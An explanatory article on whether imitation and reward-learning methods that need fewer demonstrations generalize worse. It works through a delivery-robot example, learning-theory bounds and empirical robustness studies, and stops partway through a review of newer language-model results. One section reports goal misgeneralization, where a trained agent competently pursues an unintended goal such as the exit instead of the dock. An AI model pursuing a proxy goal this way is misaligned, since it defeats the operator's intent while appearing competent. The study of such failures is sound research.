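# Sample efficiency and out-of-distribution reliability in learning values from demonstrations

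## What do "fewer examples" and "reliable in new settings" mean?

In learning from demonstrations, a machine learning system works out how to act from recorded examples of a person, or another capable system, doing a task well. Engineers use it when a goal is easier to show than to write down. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988 that learned to mimic human drivers, since good driving is hard to define with a formula. The paper treats the helpfulness and harmlessness of chatbots as similarly hard to define. A machine can learn values from examples in this sense, because the recordings contain some evidence of which outcomes the demonstrator wants and which they avoid.

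Demonstrations take human time, so researchers want methods that need few of them. They also want the learned behavior to be reliable in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. These two aims may conflict, because a method that generalizes from only a few examples may have to guess. Testing whether they do is hard, partly because "fewer examples" and "reliable in new settings" each have several meanings.

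### The dock and the exit

Suppose an operator steers a delivery robot on a number of trips through an office building, and every trip ends at a charging dock right beside the exit. The recorded trips fit two goals equally well, reaching the dock and reaching the exit, but the operator means the dock. The robot is then moved to a second building, where the dock and the exit are at opposite ends of a corridor. If it has learned to reach the exit, it drives smoothly to the door and waits there until its battery runs out. Another thousand trips in the first building would not have prevented this, because they would also have fit both goals.

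A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as a robot's position, the objects around it and its battery charge. An *action* is what the robot does next. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A *reward function* represents a goal by scoring how good states or actions are. The *dynamics* are how the state changes in response to an action, for example how far the robot rolls after it brakes. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard formalism that combines these, the Markov decision process. In this process, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the best policy collects the most total reward.

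Sun and van der Schaar apply the same terms to language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the dynamics append that token to the text. The reward is not given, so developers have to estimate it from data.

*Behavioral cloning* splits the recorded trips into state-action pairs and trains a policy to predict the operator's action from the state, as an image classifier predicts a label from an image. It picks the policy π that maximizes the average of log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs. The robot needs no practice runs, and the procedure never estimates a goal. In the second building, the cloned policy's behavior depends on how its network happens to respond to unfamiliar views. It may head for the exit sign, or turn left at the third door because that was the right move in the recorded trips. Supervised fine-tuning, which further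 trains a language model to reproduce example responses, is behavioral cloning applied to text.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) tries to recover the goal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. The learner looks for a reward under which the operator's trips would have been good choices, then computes a policy that maximizes it. Much of the method's appeal is that the learner can use the same reward to compute a new policy in a new building. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task." Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) are more guarded in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They write that a cloned policy is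 tied to the dynamics it trained on, whereas a reward can "in principle" transfer to others. That qualification matters because several reward functions can produce the same optimal policy, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes. In the first building, "reach the dock" and "reach the exit" are such a pair. If the dock is elsewhere in a new building, an IRL method that settled on "reach the exit" will plan an efficient route to the exit instead of the dock.

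Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced a popular hybrid, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a second network cannot distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's.

### Fewer of what?

*Sample efficiency* is how few examples a method needs to reach a given level of performance in the setting it trained in. Any claim about it has to state the level, because one method may need fewer trips than another to reach 80 percent successful deliveries but more trips to reach 99 percent. A bigger problem is that "examples" refers to at least four different quantities in the literature.

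Demonstrations are the obvious unit for counting examples, but they vary in length. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs, so four demonstrations contained about 200 recorded decisions. Four demonstrations of a trip across a large building might contain thousands.

"Fewer examples" can also mean fewer environments in which someone demonstrates. Kirk and colleagues call this *context-efficiency* and distinguish it from sample efficiency. The standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of video games with machine-generated levels, allows only 200 training levels but 25 million steps of play, so it limits environments much more tightly than samples. Which count matters more depends on which is harder to increase. Villin and colleagues have in mind a robotics lab that can easily change the friction or mass of an object but needs a skilled operator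 for every demonstration. The delivery company could face the opposite problem, since a tenth trip in the same building takes only a few minutes, but adding an environment means finding another building.

Interactions are steps the learner takes in the environment without human steering. Behavioral cloning needs none, while GAIL needs a great many. Ho and Ermon describe GAIL as quite sample-efficient in expert data, but training it took about as many interactions as training the expert policies from the true objective. *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (Blondé and Kalousis, 2018) uses "sample-efficient" to mean needing fewer interactions. Its method cut GAIL's interactions by up to several orders of magnitude, which reduces the simulation required but not the human teacher's work.

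Training tokens become relevant with language models, which are trained on large amounts of text before they are given a task. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, compared models trained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens, and found that those trained on more text needed fewer labeled examples to reach the same accuracy. So a model can need few demonstrations because it has already been trained on a lot of text. Some of that text may also bear on the ambiguity that the demonstrations leave open. For example, if a robot is built on a model trained on text about batteries, that text gives it a reason to prefer the dock that no trip in the first building supplied.

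Demonstrations are usually the scarce quantity for human teachers, so "sample efficiency" without further qualification is best read as needing fewer demonstrations. A claim that method A is "more efficient" than method B still needs to include all four counts so that readers can tell which ones method A reduced.

### Reliable where?

A setting is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it differs from the one that produced the training examples. *OOD reliability* is how well a learned policy or reward performs in such settings. A method can perform well under one kind of change and fail under another.

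- **Starting states.** The robot begins on a different floor, or with furniture in its way.
- **Appearance.** The walls are a new color, or the light is dimmer, and the right route is the same as before.
- **Dynamics.** A polished floor lengthens the braking distance.
- **Situations that call for different behavior.** The dock is somewhere else, so the old route is now wrong.

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies a change as *visual* if the robot's first camera images differ, *semantic* if the instruction differs, and *behavioral* if an expert would act differently. One change can be several of these at once. Moving an object the task depends on is both visual and behavioral. Putting a heavier parcel in the same box is only behavioral, which makes it harder to handle because the image doesn't show the difference.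 *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) similarly distinguishes perceptual changes from contexts that require substantially different behavior, and its test variants alter features such as layout, color or friction.

Existing test beds cover these shifts unevenly. Of the 55 environments in Kirk and colleagues' catalog, 42 vary the starting state and 29 the appearance, but only 19 vary the dynamics. They explain that rearranging or repainting a simulated scene is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. A claim that a method "generalizes well" may therefore be based on tests of the shifts that were easiest to build.

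The dock-and-exit problem is of a type that Kirk and colleagues single out, in which two factors are linked throughout training and the test breaks the link. Here the factors are the positions of the dock and the exit. Even if every corridor and sign in the second building were familiar, the robot would still encounter a combination of positions it had not seen in training. If the link in training is tight enough, the learner cannot find out that the two factors can vary separately.

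A single success rate also combines two kinds of failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes *capability misgeneralization*, in which a policy acts incompetently in the new setting, from *goal misgeneralization*, in which it competently pursues something unintended. A robot that gets stuck in a stairwell is an example of the first, and the robot waiting at the exit is an example of the second. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced a very similar mistake to the waiting robot's in a video game. They trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far right end, then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned from reward and never saw a demonstration, so goal misgeneralization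 is not limited to imitation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the failure for any learning method, and adds the condition that the system must have been capable of pursuing the intended goal.

The distinction matters in practice because better navigation would get the robot out of the stairwell, but would bring the other robot to the wrong door sooner.

Finally, reliability can refer to the average or to the worst case. Suppose the dock is beside the exit in nine buildings out of ten. A robot that heads for the exit then has an average success rate of 90 percent, even though it always fails in the tenth building. Villin and colleagues use the worst case. For each set of dynamics, they take the best score achievable under the expert's true reward, subtract the score of the policy that is optimal for the inferred reward, and judge the method by the largest of these gaps. This test is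 stricter than an average and more relevant when a single failure could do serious harm.

### A fair comparison

A robot trained by method A may make more deliveries in the second building than one trained by method B simply because A is better everywhere, not because A is more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found a strong effect of this kind in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Among 78 standard image classifiers, accuracy on the usual test set almost perfectly predicted accuracy on a newly collected version of it.

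In their illustration, one model scores 0.80 on the standard test and 0.75 on the shifted one, while another scores 0.90 and 0.76. The second model scores slightly higher on the shifted test, but its score drops 14 points between tests, compared with 5 for the first. Comparing drops is also flawed because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, a policy that acts at random shows no drop.

Taori and colleagues proposed *effective robustness* instead, meaning performance in the new setting beyond what performance in the training setting would predict:

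ρ = acc_new − β(acc_train)

Here β(x) is the accuracy that ordinary models with training-setting accuracy x reach in the new setting, as estimated by a line fitted to many such models. Continuing the example with invented baselines, suppose ordinary models at 0.80 in the training setting reach 0.68 in the new one, and those at 0.90 reach 0.80. The first model then has an effective robustness of +0.07 and the second −0.04. A lab with only two methods and no fitted line can control for original performance more directly by training both robots until they succeed equally often in the first building, then moving both to the second. Any difference there cannot come from one robot having been better at the original task.

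An intervention could raise ρ while lowering accuracy in both settings, so Taori and colleagues pair it with *relative robustness*, the change in new-setting accuracy that the intervention causes. The measure is also harder to apply when the methods learn from different data. If one robot trained in a single building and another in five, it is unclear on which building their performance should be equal. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) raises the same issue for image classifiers, and labels the original measure "single-ID" because it relies on one in-distribution test set.

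### What the answer could look like

The relevant comparison is between methods that need different numbers of demonstrations to perform equally well in the training setting. Cutting one robot's trips from a hundred to five would probably make it perform worse in both buildings, and would be little evidence of whether methods that need fewer demonstrations are generally less reliable in new settings.

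One possible answer is that methods that need fewer examples transfer worse to new settings. A method that settles on a goal after only three trips must also be relying on its *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis to another when both fit the data. If that bias favors big, well-lit landmarks, the robot will settle on the exit sign early. The evidence for this would be that, among methods that perform equally well in the training setting, those that need fewer examples score lower in new settings, across many tasks and many ways of reducing the number of examples.

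Fewer examples might instead go with better transfer. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a language dataset in which the word "cat" happens to signal a particular label. A model that never encounters the word in training cannot learn this false clue. Similarly, a model trained on fewer examples has less chance to learn accidental patterns in the training setting. To support this view, the method that needs fewer examples would have to score higher in new settings at equal training performance, again consistently rather than in one favorable test.

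The remaining possibility is that sample efficiency by itself predicts neither better nor worse reliability in new settings. A robot with prior knowledge about charging and a robot with a bias toward exit signs might need equally few trips, but only the first would find the dock in a building where it isn't beside the exit. Evidence for this answer would be differences in reliability that change direction with the task, the kind of shift or the source of the efficiency, which is roughly what Liu and colleagues report for language tasks. Differences that stay near zero would also support it, if the tests were precise enough to detect a real one. A single comparison with no visible gap would not be enough. The tests also have to include settings where the goals that fit the training data lead to different behavior, because both robots would reach the dock in any building where it is beside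 the exit.

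## Does learning theory predict a trade-off?

Learning theory does not predict that methods needing fewer examples will generally be less reliable in new settings. It does explain that a method can learn from few examples by starting with stronger assumptions. Those assumptions may not hold in the new setting, and it is often impossible to tell from the demonstrations whether they will.

The mathematics is simplest for two-way choices, so suppose the delivery robot learns from each trip only whether the operator turned left or right out of the starting position. Each trip starts from a random position. Later decisions in a trip depend on earlier ones, so they need separate bounds. A *hypothesis* is a rule that gives a turn for every starting position in any building, such as "turn toward the dock." The *hypothesis class*, H, is the set of rules the learner considers.

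### The price of a large class

Suppose H contains a finite number |H| of rules, and the learner always returns one that fits all m recorded trips. The developer wants a probability of at least 1 − δ that this rule will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of future trips in the same building. In the Princeton lecture notes *COS 511*, Schapire and Mittal (2013) work out how many recorded trips are enough.

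1. Take one bad rule, meaning a rule with an error rate above ε. It gets a random trip right with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits m independent trips with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. H contains at most |H| bad rules. The probability that at least one of them fits every trip is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so it is at most |H|e^(−εm).
3. Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound:

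m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With ε = δ = 0.05, about 198 trips are enough for a class of 1,000 rules and about 336 for a class of a million. Making the class a thousand times larger adds only 138 trips, because the number of trips grows with the logarithm of the class size.

If the developer had fixed a single rule in advance, about 60 error-free trips would have been enough to trust it. But the learner picks its rule after seeing the trips, and with enough rules to pick from, a bad one may fit by luck. The ln|H| term raises the required number of trips to account for this. Schapire and Mittal warn against a tempting proof that gets the lower figure for a class of any size by treating the returned rule as if it had been fixed beforehand.

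An infinite class can still be learnable. For example, the rules in a class might assign "left" to one side of a cutoff point in a corridor and "right" to the other. There are infinitely many cutoffs, but on m starting positions they produce only m + 1 different patterns of turns. An adjusted bound uses the number of patterns in place of |H|.

The first bound treats all rules alike. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives a more general version in which each rule h has a weight P(h), called a prior. The weights add up to at most 1, and the developer has to fix them before seeing any data. For a rule that fits every trip, the requirement becomes:

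m ≥ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Equal weights of 1/|H| give the original bound. If the learner considers a million rules but gives "turn toward the dock" a weight of 0.1, about 106 trips are enough for that rule instead of 336. A rule with a weight of one in a billion would need about 474. Since the total weight is limited, reducing the number of trips needed for some rules increases it for others. Langford connects this to simplicity. A rule that takes b bits to write down in a language fixed in advance can have weight 2^(−b), so rules with short descriptions need fewer examples.

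Efficiency therefore comes from assumptions, which either leave rules out of the class or give them little weight. These assumptions are fairly safe in the training setting. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, points out that the weighted bound holds whatever the relation between the weights and the data. If all the favored rules fit badly, the guarantee is poor but still true. A developer who made the wrong assumptions will see that the robot needs more trips or can't fit the ones it has.

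That safety depends on future trips coming from the same source as the recorded ones, so it isn't guaranteed in a second building. Langford calls independent draws from a single distribution the only unverifiable assumption in the model. McAllester's *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1999) likewise limits its guarantees to "IID settings," where examples are independent and identically distributed.

### Rules that agree in one building and not in the next

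The *version space* is the set of rules in H that fit every example so far. With enough trips, the bound applies to every rule in the version space at once. Two rules that are each wrong on at most 5 percent of trips in the first building can disagree on at most 10 percent of trips there. The bound does not limit how often they disagree anywhere else.

"Turn toward the dock" and "turn toward the exit" both stay in the version space no matter how many trips the operator records in the first building. In the second building, they disagree at every starting position between the dock and the exit. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) make the same point about whole policies in *Learning When to Stop*: if the expert's states in the two environments don't overlap, even infinite data from the first cannot determine the expert's actions in the second.

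What the robot does there depends on its inductive bias, but the bound is the same whether or not that bias is a good one. Suppose one developer's class has 1,000 rules, including "dock" but not "exit," and another's has 1,000 rules, including "exit" but not "dock." The same 198 trips are enough for both. If those trips rule out every other rule, the first developer's robot finds the dock in the second building, while the other developer's robot waits at the door. The same is true of weights, since a weight of 0.1 on "exit" saves as many trips as a weight of 0.1 on "dock."

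D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that this kind of hidden disagreement was common in the deep learning systems of the time. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on new data from the training setting. To test for this, they trained the same model repeatedly, changing only details such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights.

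Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on corrupted ones. The spread depended on the kind of change, and the standard deviation was only 0.3 points when the images differed in brightness. A larger model, first trained on 300 million other images, averaged 55.5 percent on pixelated images, but its copies varied more than the ResNet-50 copies on images with altered contrast.

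D'Amour and colleagues ran a similar experiment, closer to the subject of values, on BERT, an early language model. They trained 100 versions to judge how similar two sentences are, and all had accuracy scores between 0.87 and 0.90. But when the sentences mentioned professions, the correlation between a version's judgments and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Ordinary test accuracy barely predicted how much a version relied on gender.

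Even simple models can be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues also simulated an epidemic with a textbook model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. For example, the invented values β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day, but the first pair implies a peak with about 30 percent of the population infected at once, and the second a peak of about 5 percent. This ambiguity arose even though the simulated data came from exactly the model being fitted. Epidemiologists deal with it by bringing in other evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus, and the equivalent for the robot would be some knowledge about batteries.

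D'Amour and colleagues separate underspecification from a different problem, in which the unintended cue improves predictions in the training setting. In one case they cite, a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks carried some of the doctors' judgment, so the most accurate predictor on that data had to use them. More examples of the same kind would only have strengthened the classifier's reliance on them. The robot's case is milder because the intended rule fits the trips exactly as well as the unintended one, so a better bias would be enough to fix it.

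These experiments are good evidence that equally accurate predictors can behave differently out of distribution. But they kept the training data fixed, so they did not compare methods that need different numbers of examples.

Later work on language models suggests that the random seed may matter less than it did in earlier work. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters in 45 new runs and found that training went very similarly across seeds, apart from some outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models trained from different seeds. After a period of divergence, the predictions of larger models grew more alike again late in training, but those of the smallest models did not. Agreement was weaker on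 infrequent words, for which the training text offers less evidence.

However, runs can agree and still be wrong. If a bias toward exits is strong enough, every copy of the robot will go to the exit. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports something similar in coding models given incomplete task descriptions. On MBPP, a benchmark of short programming problems, all ten attempts at the same incomplete task produced programs with indistinguishable behavior in 50.3 to 73.0 percent of cases, depending on the model and test. The models also often missed the intended meaning. The parallel is loose because the gap was in the prompt, not the training data. Still, a developer who checked for ambiguity by comparing the attempts would have missed it in at least half of those tasks.

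### What has to carry over

A guarantee for the second building needs some assumption that connects it to the first. The best-known result of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any rule h in the class:

err_new(h) ≤ err_train(h) + ½d + λ

(The full version has another term, which covers the uncertainty from estimating d with limited data and shrinks as the samples grow.)

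The first term is the rule's error rate in the training setting, which demonstrations can reduce.

The second term, ½d, measures how much the two settings differ in ways that affect the outputs of rules in H. Any two rules in H disagree at some rate in the training setting and at some rate in the new one, and ½d is the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs of rules. If every rule in H ignores wall color, repainting the building leaves d unchanged. Developers can estimate d from photographs of the second building, without any new demonstrations, because measuring whether two rules disagree doesn't require knowing which one is correct.

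The last term, λ, is the smallest joint error of any rule in H, where a rule's joint error is the sum of its error rates in the training setting and the new one. If λ is large, no rule in H works well in both settings. Estimating λ requires someone to show the right turns in the second building, so photographs alone are not enough.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule with the smallest joint error λ, which is the sum of its error rates in the training setting and the new setting. In the new setting, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than in the training setting, where it is at most the sum of their error rates. The error rate of h in the new setting is therefore at most its training error plus ½d plus λ.

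Three very small classes show what happens when a developer removes rules. Every rule is perfect in the first building. The trip counts come from the finite-class bound with ε = δ = 0.05.

| Rules in the class | Trips that are enough | ½d | λ | Limit on error in the second building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock and exit | 74 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dock only | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exit only | 60 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

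With both rules in the class, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because a rule cannot be wrong more than 100 percent of the time. Removing either rule saves 14 trips and reduces ½d to zero. The robot is then certain to succeed in the second building if "exit" was removed, but certain to fail if "dock" was removed.

The same pattern holds for larger classes. Removing rules can never raise ½d, because there are fewer pairs to compare, or lower λ, because there are fewer candidates for the best rule. So a method that gets its efficiency from a smaller class should do better in the new setting if the class still contains a rule that works in both places, and worse if it doesn't. If the missing rule also matters in the first building, the robot can't fit the trips, which warns the developer. Assumptions that hold throughout training and fail afterward are dangerous because they give no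 such warning.

The bound alone can't rank two methods, though, because it only limits how badly each can do. A robot that considers both rules has a limit of 1 but may happen to choose the dock and make no mistakes.

### What no learner can guarantee

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a learner cannot, in general, do without such assumptions, even if it can study the second building before acting in it. Their learner gets any number of labeled examples from the training setting and unlabeled examples from the new one. They consider three assumptions: the discrepancy d is small, λ is small, and the correct answer for any given input is the same in both settings (*covariate shift*).

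The first two assumptions together are enough for learning to succeed, but covariate shift with only one of them is not. In either case, for every learner there is some way of assigning the correct answers such that, with probability at least one half, the learner is wrong on at least half of the new inputs.

The robot is an example of what goes wrong when λ is small and d is large. One operator might want the dock in both buildings, and another might want the exit in both. The class contains a perfect rule for each operator. Their recorded trips in the first building are identical, and so are the photographs of the second. Any turn in the second building that is right for one operator is wrong for the other, so a policy's error rates for the two operators add up to 1, and it must be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

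Learning fails in a different way when d is small and λ is large. In the paper's example, adapted here to a corridor with numbered floor tiles, every training trip starts on an odd tile, where the correct turn is always to the right, and every new trip starts on an even tile, where it is always to the left. The learner considers only rules that give "left" for tiles before a single cutoff and "right" for tiles after it. With enough narrow tiles, these rules can barely distinguish the two sets of starting positions, so d is close to zero. The correct turn on any given tile never changes either. But the rule that fits the training trips gives "right" almost everywhere, so it is wrong on almost every even tile.

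Both theorems are worst-case results. They show that a bad case exists for every learner, but not how often such cases occur. If nearly all operators want the dock, a robot that assumes this will nearly always be right. But it will be relying on knowledge about operators that it could not have gained from any number of trips in the first building.

### Loose bounds and large networks

A sample of 198 trips is enough for any class of 1,000 rules and any pattern of trips, so a particular learner may need far fewer. Langford constructs problems on which the prior-weighted bound is almost exactly right, but also reports that bounds of this type are often too loose and that only a small fraction have proved useful on real problems. Comparing the bounds for two imitation methods would therefore not show which one needs fewer demonstrations in practice.

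Large neural networks are a particularly poor fit. If a class can produce every possible pattern of answers on m examples, as a network flexible enough to memorize any set of labels can, the number of patterns is 2^m and its logarithm grows as fast as m. Schapire and Mittal note that the bound is then useless, because each new example raises the requirement by at least as much as it helps. McAllester's later version of the weighted bound can handle continuous parameters by measuring how far training moves a distribution over models away from the prior, but it still covers only the training setting.

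D'Amour and colleagues analyzed a simplified neural network under a change of setting. Its first layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second. In the limit of very large networks and datasets, two networks with different random first layers have indistinguishable error in the training setting. But a small shift in the inputs can roughly triple one network's error while barely affecting the other's. The shift has to be designed to target a specific network, so the result shows that the vulnerability exists but not that ordinary changes of setting will trigger it.

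The adaptation bounds allow a wide range of accuracies in the new setting for any given accuracy in the old one, but measurements on real image classifiers are often more regular. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models and found that on many shifts the two accuracies lie close to a line when plotted on a suitable scale. Training on anywhere from 1 to 80 percent of a standard image dataset moved models along this line. This result comes from giving the same methods less data, so it doesn't show whether methods that need less data would also stay on the line.

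On some shifts, the range is as wide as the theory allows. One dataset that Miller and colleagues tested contains images of breast tissue from several hospitals, which stain and photograph their samples differently. Among models with 95 percent accuracy on the hospitals in the training data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent.

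## Are models that learn from fewer examples more robust in general?

Models that learn from fewer examples are not more robust in general. Liu and colleagues tested this directly on language tasks in 2022. The models that needed fewer examples were more robust on average in some tasks and no different in others, and they were less robust on some individual test sets. The models in that study are long out of date, but there appears to be no published repeat of its full design with current models, only newer experiments that cover parts of it.

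### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Comparing models' efficiency and robustness fairly requires them to have equal accuracy in the training setting, but it is hard to train two models to exactly the same accuracy. Liu and colleagues instead trained each model on subsets of different sizes and interpolated between the results. In an invented example, suppose that after 500 examples model A scores 80 percent in the training setting and 70 percent in a new one, and that after 1,000 examples it scores 84 and 74 percent. Linear interpolation gives an estimate of 82 percent in the training setting and 72 percent in the new one after about 750 examples. If model B reaches 82 percent in the training setting after 300 examples and scores 75 percent in the new one, it is both more efficient and more robust than A. Liu and colleagues also retuned hyperparameters such as the learning rate for each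 subset size, choosing the values that worked best in the training setting.

They used 14 datasets from three tasks:

- **Natural language inference.** The model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.
- **Sentiment analysis.** The model decides whether a review is positive or negative.
- **Extractive question answering.** The model finds the words in a passage that answer a question.

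A model might train on questions about Wikipedia articles, for example, and then face questions about news stories, Reddit posts or biomedical text.

The researchers tried three ways of reducing the number of labeled examples a model needs, changing one thing at a time. The first was prompting, which rewrites a task as text for the model to complete. They compared ordinary fine-tuning of BERT, fine-tuning with prompts, and "zero-shot" prompting with no labeled examples. The second was model size, which they varied by using five versions of BERT with 2 to 24 layers. The third was the amount of text used in pretraining, the general training that comes before any particular task.

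### Results for the three changes

Each change made models more sample-efficient in every task where the researchers tried it, although prompting did so only when labeled data was scarce. The effect on average robustness varied:

| Change | Language inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting during fine-tuning | Higher with little data | Higher with little data | Not tested |
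| Larger model | About the same | Higher | About the same |
| More pretraining | Higher | Higher | About the same |

The benefits of prompting shrank as the training set grew. With about 1,000 labeled examples for inference, or about 130 for sentiment, models fine-tuned with and without prompts performed about equally on both measures.

In zero-shot prompting, models were on or below the robustness trend line for models fine-tuned with prompts. This counts against the idea that a model trained on fewer examples learns fewer accidental patterns, because a model with no labeled examples should then be the most robust.

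Averages also hid differences between test sets. Prompting helped models learn from fewer examples on MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset, but did not make them more robust on SNLI, a similar dataset. More pretraining did not change average robustness in question answering, but it did improve robustness on biomedical questions.

In one case, the more efficient models were less robust. Larger models trained on SST-2, a set of single-sentence movie reviews, had lower effective robustness on IMDb, where reviews are whole paragraphs. They scored higher than smaller models on SST-2 but about the same on IMDb, so their IMDb accuracy was lower than their SST-2 accuracy would predict. Liu and colleagues attribute this to IMDb's inputs being much longer than those the models trained on, which extra size didn't help them handle. Switching to a larger model would therefore do little harm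 if the developer kept all the training data. But if the developer collected only enough examples to reach the same SST-2 accuracy as before, the larger model would do worse on IMDb than the smaller one.

Average robustness did not fall overall in any of the eight combinations of task and change. This is some evidence against the view that efficient methods generally transfer worse, but it covers only one source of efficiency, because all three changes help a model make better use of general pretraining. None of them resembles giving the delivery robot a strong bias toward exits, which would also reduce the number of examples it needs.

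These are also classification and question-answering tasks, in which each example is labeled with the right answer. The model never has to infer what someone wants from their behavior, and its answers don't affect the next input, whereas a robot's wrong turn changes what it encounters next.

### Why more task data may not help

For image classifiers, the line Miller and colleagues found between accuracy in the training setting and accuracy in a new one can fit very closely. Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the line accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation in rescaled accuracy on a newly collected test set.

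They offer a simple mathematical model of how such a line can arise. Two classes of examples form round clouds centered at μ and −μ, with spread σ, in a space with d dimensions. In the new setting, the first center moves to αμ + βΔ and the second to its mirror image, while the spread becomes γσ. Here Δ is a random direction of length 1, and α, β and γ are fixed positive numbers. A linear classifier separates the clouds using a list of weights, θ. If Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve, then:

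Φ⁻¹(acc_new) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_train) + (β/γσ)(θ·Δ/|θ|)

The last term depends on how closely the random shift lines up with the direction the classifier uses. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen without knowledge of it, so the term shrinks roughly as 1/√d, leaving a straight line with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 84.1 percent accuracy in the training setting would have about 75.8 percent in the new one, and one with 97.7 percent would have about 91.9 percent.

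The number of training examples doesn't appear in this formula. More examples can improve θ and so raise both accuracies, but they only move the classifier along the line. The classifier can leave the line only if θ is related to Δ. Pretraining can create a helpful relation if the extra data contains information about the shift. The relation can also be harmful, and Miller and colleagues note that an adversary who knows the classifier can choose a shift that breaks the pattern. Moving the dock away from the exit would have much the same effect on a robot that relies on the exit, even if nobody intended it.

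Miller and colleagues' experiments with pretrained models had mixed results, as expected on this account. After fine-tuning for CIFAR-10 and for satellite images, models pretrained on ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection, followed the same line as models trained from scratch. On photos from wildlife cameras in new locations, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's range of viewpoints helps with new camera positions but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

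Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tracked the effective robustness of pretrained image models during fine-tuning. It rose, peaked and then fell. By the end, none was left on ImageNetV2, a remake of the ImageNet test set, although some remained on two other test sets. Models that started from random weights never had significant effective robustness. Larger and more diverse pretraining data produced a higher peak.

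Accuracy in the new setting kept rising while effective robustness faded, but more slowly than the line predicted. Stopping early would therefore have lowered accuracy in both settings. Andreassen and colleagues tried mixing ImageNet pictures back in while fine-tuning a model on CIFAR-10. This kept its ImageNet accuracy at 63 percent instead of 39, but did not preserve any more of its effective robustness. Forgetting the original task is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

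The three studies are fairly consistent. Task examples mostly move a model along the line, pretraining can lift it above the line, and long fine-tuning tends to bring it back. Similarly, the benefit that Liu and colleagues found from prompting appeared with little data and disappeared with more. The similarity is only partial because Andreassen and colleagues varied the length of training, not the number of examples.

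The zero-shot results may differ between image and language models because the studies used different baselines. Zero-shot image models were above a line drawn through ordinary classifiers trained for the task. Zero-shot language models were on or below the line that Liu and colleagues drew through pretrained models fine-tuned with prompts. A zero-shot model could easily be more robust than ordinary classifiers without being more robust than fine-tuned pretrained models.

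### Evidence from newer language models

The closest thing to a replication is *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025), which compared three commercial language models fine-tuned on 10,000 SNLI examples with older BERT-family models fine-tuned on all 550,000. One pair happened to score almost the same in-distribution, with 92.61 percent for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 92.63 percent for RoBERTa-large. On six difficult out-of-distribution test sets, Gemini averaged 65.9 percent and RoBERTa 42.6 percent.

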